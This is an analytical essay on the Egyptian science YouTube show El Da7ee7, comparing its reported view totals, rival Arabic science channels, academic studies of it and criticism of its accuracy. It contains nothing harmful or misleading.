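El Ghandour has a huge audience, but the published view totals are hard to compare. Elgarhy credited the show with more than 1 billion views in spring 2023. Ithra's 2024 speaker profile gives over 2.5 billion, and the farewell post quoted by Okaz gives 4.7 billion for the New Media years alone. Together, these figures would mean that the show took almost nine years to reach its first billion views, then gained at least 3.7 billion in under three. That is possible, but people were more likely counting different things.

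Elgarhy's figure covers the show since 2014, but she doesn't name the platforms, so it may be for YouTube alone. Ithra's figure covers "over 500 videos", roughly his whole career, at an average of five million views each. The 4.7 billion figure leaves out his solo videos and the AJ+ years but includes every platform.

Most of the 4.7 billion views appear to have come from outside the producer's YouTube channel. vidIQ's *New Media Academy Life* (2025) lists 1.35 billion views for the channel in August 2025, from about 1,820 videos, of which only a few hundred can be El Da7ee7 episodes. At the rate it was growing, the channel would have reached about 1.6 billion views by the time the partnership ended. Even if all of those were for El Da7ee7, they would make up only about a third of the total. One season ran on the Museum of the Future's channel, and much of the rest probably came from short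 clips on social media. Short-video platforms generally count a view as soon as a clip starts playing, so someone who swipes away after two seconds can add as much to the total as someone who watches for half an hour.

These totals are also a poor measure of how many people have watched, because a fan who has seen three hundred episodes counts at least three hundred times.

Views per episode are more informative. Abdelraouf gives an average of 2 to 3 million for the AJ+ years. That looks slightly high, because the eight episodes he lists average just under 2 million, ranging from 1 million for "Survival" to 3 million for "Why on earth do we die?" These are still very high numbers for episodes of about 15 minutes on subjects such as genes or free will.

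### Why his own channel is so small

El Ghandour's own YouTube channel had 218 videos, 2.18 million subscribers and 56 million views in May 2025, according to *Engaging science* (Daoudi and Awais, 2026). Those views were little more than one per cent of the 4.7 billion views. Most episodes are on the channels of the organisations that produced or carried them, and New Media Academy Life alone had 6.84 million subscribers.

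This arrangement meant that other people owned much of his audience. When he left AJ+ and then New Media, the subscribers stayed behind.

He is also said to have 12 million followers, a figure that probably combines several platforms. CreatorDB's *Da7ee7* (2026) counts 10.9 million in August 2026: 5.2 million on TikTok, 3.19 million on Instagram and 2.51 million on YouTube. It leaves out Facebook, where the show posted its farewell, and the three accounts were together gaining about 280,000 followers a month, so a total of 12 million is believable. Many people must follow him on more than one platform, though.

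### The field in 2015

The best-known Egyptian science programme before YouTube was *Science and Faith*, which Mostafa Mahmoud presented on television for 28 years from 1971. According to Abdelraouf, Mahmoud used simple language and linked each subject to God's power and the miraculous design of the universe. Many Egyptians therefore grew up with popular science that was also religious. El Ghandour kept the simple language but left out the religious framing, which helps explain why some viewers took his silence about God as an argument against God.

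Abdelraouf calls El Da7ee7 the first Arabic YouTube channel to specialise in science, but others came before it. In August 2015, a year after El Ghandour's first video, Nature Middle East (2015) spoke to six of the region's most prominent science communicators. Unsurprisingly, he was not among them, as he had only a few hundred subscribers.

One of the six was Alyaa Gad, an Egyptian physician in Switzerland who had launched the health platform Afham.TV in 2013. She answered medical questions that Arabs are often too embarrassed to ask, and by 2015 she had more than 200 videos, nearly 150,000 subscribers and over 30 million views. Nidhal Guessoum, an astrophysicist at the American University of Sharjah in the United Arab Emirates, had made 52 YouTube episodes on astronomy with "a total budget of exactly zero dirhams". Mohamed Qasem, a Kuwaiti electrical engineer, paid for his own podcast on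 subjects from physics to biology.

The virologist Islam Hussein became known for one video. In 2014 the Egyptian army's engineers announced devices that they said could cure hepatitis C, which is very common in Egypt. Hussein, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, read what he could find about the devices and rebutted the claims in an 80-minute slide presentation. The video had 50,000 views within three days.

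All six were doctors, scientists or engineers, and most of them talked mainly about their own fields. Hussein could contradict the army because he was an expert on viruses. El Ghandour was an undergraduate when he started, and a show that covers a new subject once or twice a week has to rely on other people's expertise. But it can reach viewers who would never look for a virologist or an astronomer.

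Guessoum complained in 2015 that the Arab world had no equivalent of American and British television scientists: "We do not have our Neil deGrasse Tyson or Brian Cox." El Ghandour soon became at least as famous in Arabic, but he only partly fills that gap because, unlike Tyson and Cox, he is not a trained physicist.

### Doctors, pharmacists and a talking battery

By the time El Ghandour was working with New Media, many other Egyptians were also popularizing science in Arabic. Ahmed Samir's Egychology started in January 2015, only months after El Da7ee7, and covers a similarly wide range of subjects. Ahmed Osman presents Elm Tube ("Science Tube"). The doctor Iman El-Emam makes Espitalia, whose name plays on an Arabic word for hospital. Pharmastan covers drugs and chemicals, including aspirin and the nerve gas sarin.

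In *Simplifying Science*, Saad, a linguist at Helwan University in Egypt, looked for a common structure in two videos from each of these four channels and two from El Da7ee7. All ten videos include a greeting, an introduction to the topic, its development, a conclusion and a sign-off. Apart from the greeting, TED talks follow much the same structure. Only El Da7ee7 opens with an acted comic scene. In "The Battery", El Ghandour plays both a television interviewer and his guest, a battery.

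Like El Ghandour, these rivals speak Egyptian Arabic. El-Emam opens an episode on euthanasia by telling, in dialect, the story of Nancy Cruzan, an American woman left in a vegetative state after a car crash. She also gives the medical term in English, a habit that Abdelraouf criticises in El Ghandour. Saad noticed that later videos were longer across her sample, not only on El Da7ee7, and suggests that YouTube's recommendation system rewards watch time.

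Comedy sets El Da7ee7 apart more clearly. Mourad and colleagues analysed 174 episodes of El Da7ee7 and another YouTube knowledge show, *Ashwa'iyat* ("Randomness"), from June 2021 to June 2023. They classed 51 episodes of El Da7ee7 as satirical, compared with three of *Ashwa'iyat*. They classed nearly equal numbers as straightforwardly scientific in presentation, with 40 episodes of El Da7ee7 and 38 of *Ashwa'iyat*.

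Daoudi and Awais give comparable figures for May 2025 for three presenters' channels:

| Channel | Presenter's training | Style | Videos | Subscribers | Views |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Da7ee7 (his own channel) | Biology and education | Humorous | 218 | 2.18 million | 56 million |
| Espitalia | Medicine | Conversational | 189 | 1.27 million | 42 million |
| NidhalG (Guessoum) | Astrophysics | Academic | 387 | 558,000 | 34 million |

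On his own channel El Ghandour averages about 257,000 views a video, slightly more than El-Emam's 222,000, while Guessoum averages about 88,000. El Ghandour's large lead comes from videos on his producers' channels. Some of it is surely due to his talent, which is why the producers wanted him, but they also gave him writers, a crew and the freedom to work on the show full time. Guessoum's audience is impressive for an astronomer who started with no budget.

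### Awards and invitations

In 2019 IBC, a broadcasting trade show held in Amsterdam, shortlisted El Ghandour for its first Young Pioneer award. According to Ithra's profile, *Forbes* put him on its list of thirty influential people under thirty in the region. He has also spoken by invitation at Ithra, the World Governments Summit in Dubai, and Harvard's Arab Conference.

These honours come mostly from media, business and government, and were given more for his reach than for his accuracy. Another page at Ithra describes him as "a researcher and YouTube content creator". His work involves a lot of research, but it is the kind a journalist does.

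### What researchers have counted

Academics have studied the show more than most Arabic YouTube programmes, mostly through content analysis. Shereen Kedwany's *The Role of Egyptian Science YouTube Channels in Promoting Scientific Literacy* (2019) set out to cover every episode of El Da7ee7, Egychology and Espitalia, along with the viewers' comments. Biology was the most common subject, at 32.5 per cent. Kedwany concluded that the channels had succeeded partly because viewers discussed the information with one another in the comments.

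Mourad and colleagues found a wider mix of subjects in the New Media years. Science was the most common subject in the two shows they studied, appearing in 55 of the 174 episodes, while 53 episodes covered mixed subjects. History and culture each appeared in 29 episodes, animals and plants in 28, technology and space in 12, and sport in four. An episode could count under more than one heading. Foreign terms appeared in 62 per cent of the episodes.

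Mourad and colleagues also report that 168 of the episodes mixed Egyptian and formal Arabic, while Yasmine Ibrahim's earlier study of El Da7ee7 and Egychology put the use of dialect at 99 per cent. El Ghandour probably didn't change how he spoke. His usual greeting begins with "dear viewers" in the formal Arabic of an old-fashioned television announcer and then slips into dialect, so researchers could reasonably classify it as either mixed or Egyptian. The article by Mourad and colleagues also needs some care because its abstract reports a significant link between a presenter's specialism and the variety of subjects, but its results section reports none.

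Two other studies deal with El Da7ee7 alone. In a 2023 Algerian master's thesis, Rounaq Boucharab analysed eleven episodes from the season on the Museum of the Future's channel and concluded that the choice of subject and the visual direction did much to simplify the science. In *Pop Science through Social Media Platforms* (2025), Monia Mohamed devotes 45 pages to the show's communication strategies and challenges, and in the subtitle she calls El Ghandour "the most popular science communicator".

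To find out how viewers react, Daoudi and Awais collected 718,558 Arabic comments from the three channels in the table and used a language model to label the emotion in each. They had expected humour to make people enjoy the videos more but think about them less. The humorous videos did draw more approval and amusement, while the academic ones drew more confusion and anger. But they found no sign that humour made people think less, and concluded that jokes may even help viewers engage with difficult ideas.

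This is encouraging for El Ghandour, but the evidence is weak. The differences are statistically significant mainly because the sample is so big. In the balanced sample of about 226,000 comments, the link between a video's style and whether comments were positive, neutral or negative is about 0.03, on a scale from 0 (no link) to 1 (a perfect link).

Their measure of thinking is also odd. They counted admiration, caring and confusion as signs of it, and El Da7ee7 did slightly better overall. But Guessoum's videos drew more admiration and confusion, while El Da7ee7 drew more caring. Of the three, caring is surely the weakest sign that a viewer has thought about physics.

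Each style is also represented by only one channel, as Daoudi and Awais acknowledge, so it is hard to tell whether viewers were responding to the humour, the subject or El Ghandour himself. The comments on El Da7ee7 come from his own channel, which accounted for only a tiny share of the viewing. Nobody seems to have tested what viewers remember or understand after an episode, which is a more interesting question.

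### Criticism of its accuracy

Abdelraouf remains the show's main academic critic, and his objections are not only religious. He argues that the show is not a source of scientific knowledge by scholarly standards, because it is not peer reviewed, and that its makers choose subjects for their market appeal. Both points are largely true, but they apply to almost all popular science. Whether the episodes get the science right is a better test, and his examples on that point are mixed.

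Three of his eight episodes deal with the "selfish gene" from Richard Dawkins's book, and Abdelraouf objects that Dawkins treats people as worthless once they have passed on their genes. Dawkins doesn't say this. His book explains why some genes spread, and it ends by arguing that humans can rebel against them. Still, relying so heavily on one popular book is a weakness in the sourcing, particularly when its metaphor is so easy to misunderstand.

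Abdelraouf has a stronger case against "Free or free!", an April 2018 episode. He says El Ghandour suggested that brain chemistry and electrical activity may determine in advance whether someone commits a crime. Abdelraouf objects that this undermines responsibility and the law because both depend on free will. Many philosophers think that people can be responsible for their actions even if those actions have physical causes, and an episode on the subject ought to explain why. If El Ghandour left this out, he made the question look more settled than it is.

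The quarrel over religion involved only a small part of the show. Abdelraouf surveyed the episodes from 2016 to 2019 and found just eight that raised questions of religion and science. In Yasmine Ibrahim's sample, religious subjects were the least common, at 1.5 per cent.

Qasem, another presenter, handled the same danger differently. He avoided evolution for a long time because he feared losing listeners. When he did cover it on his podcast, he began each episode with a warning and told listeners they could learn how evolution worked without believing it. He received no complaints, and some listeners were angry that others had misinformed them about evolution all their lives. El Ghandour made a joke of not naming Darwin and got a string of refutations on YouTube. Qasem's warning may well have helped, but his listeners had also chosen a science podcast, while El Ghandour's videos reached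 millions of people who may only have wanted comedy.

A presenter could also cause offence without discussing evolution or playing a comic character. The Egyptian dermatologist Mohamed Elnazer, another of the six in Nature Middle East's article, made plain five-minute videos about health. When he explained that masturbation does not damage the knees, people called him a liar and "anti-Islam". His video on the drawbacks of hair-straightening products upset hairdressers, one of whom came to his clinic to complain.
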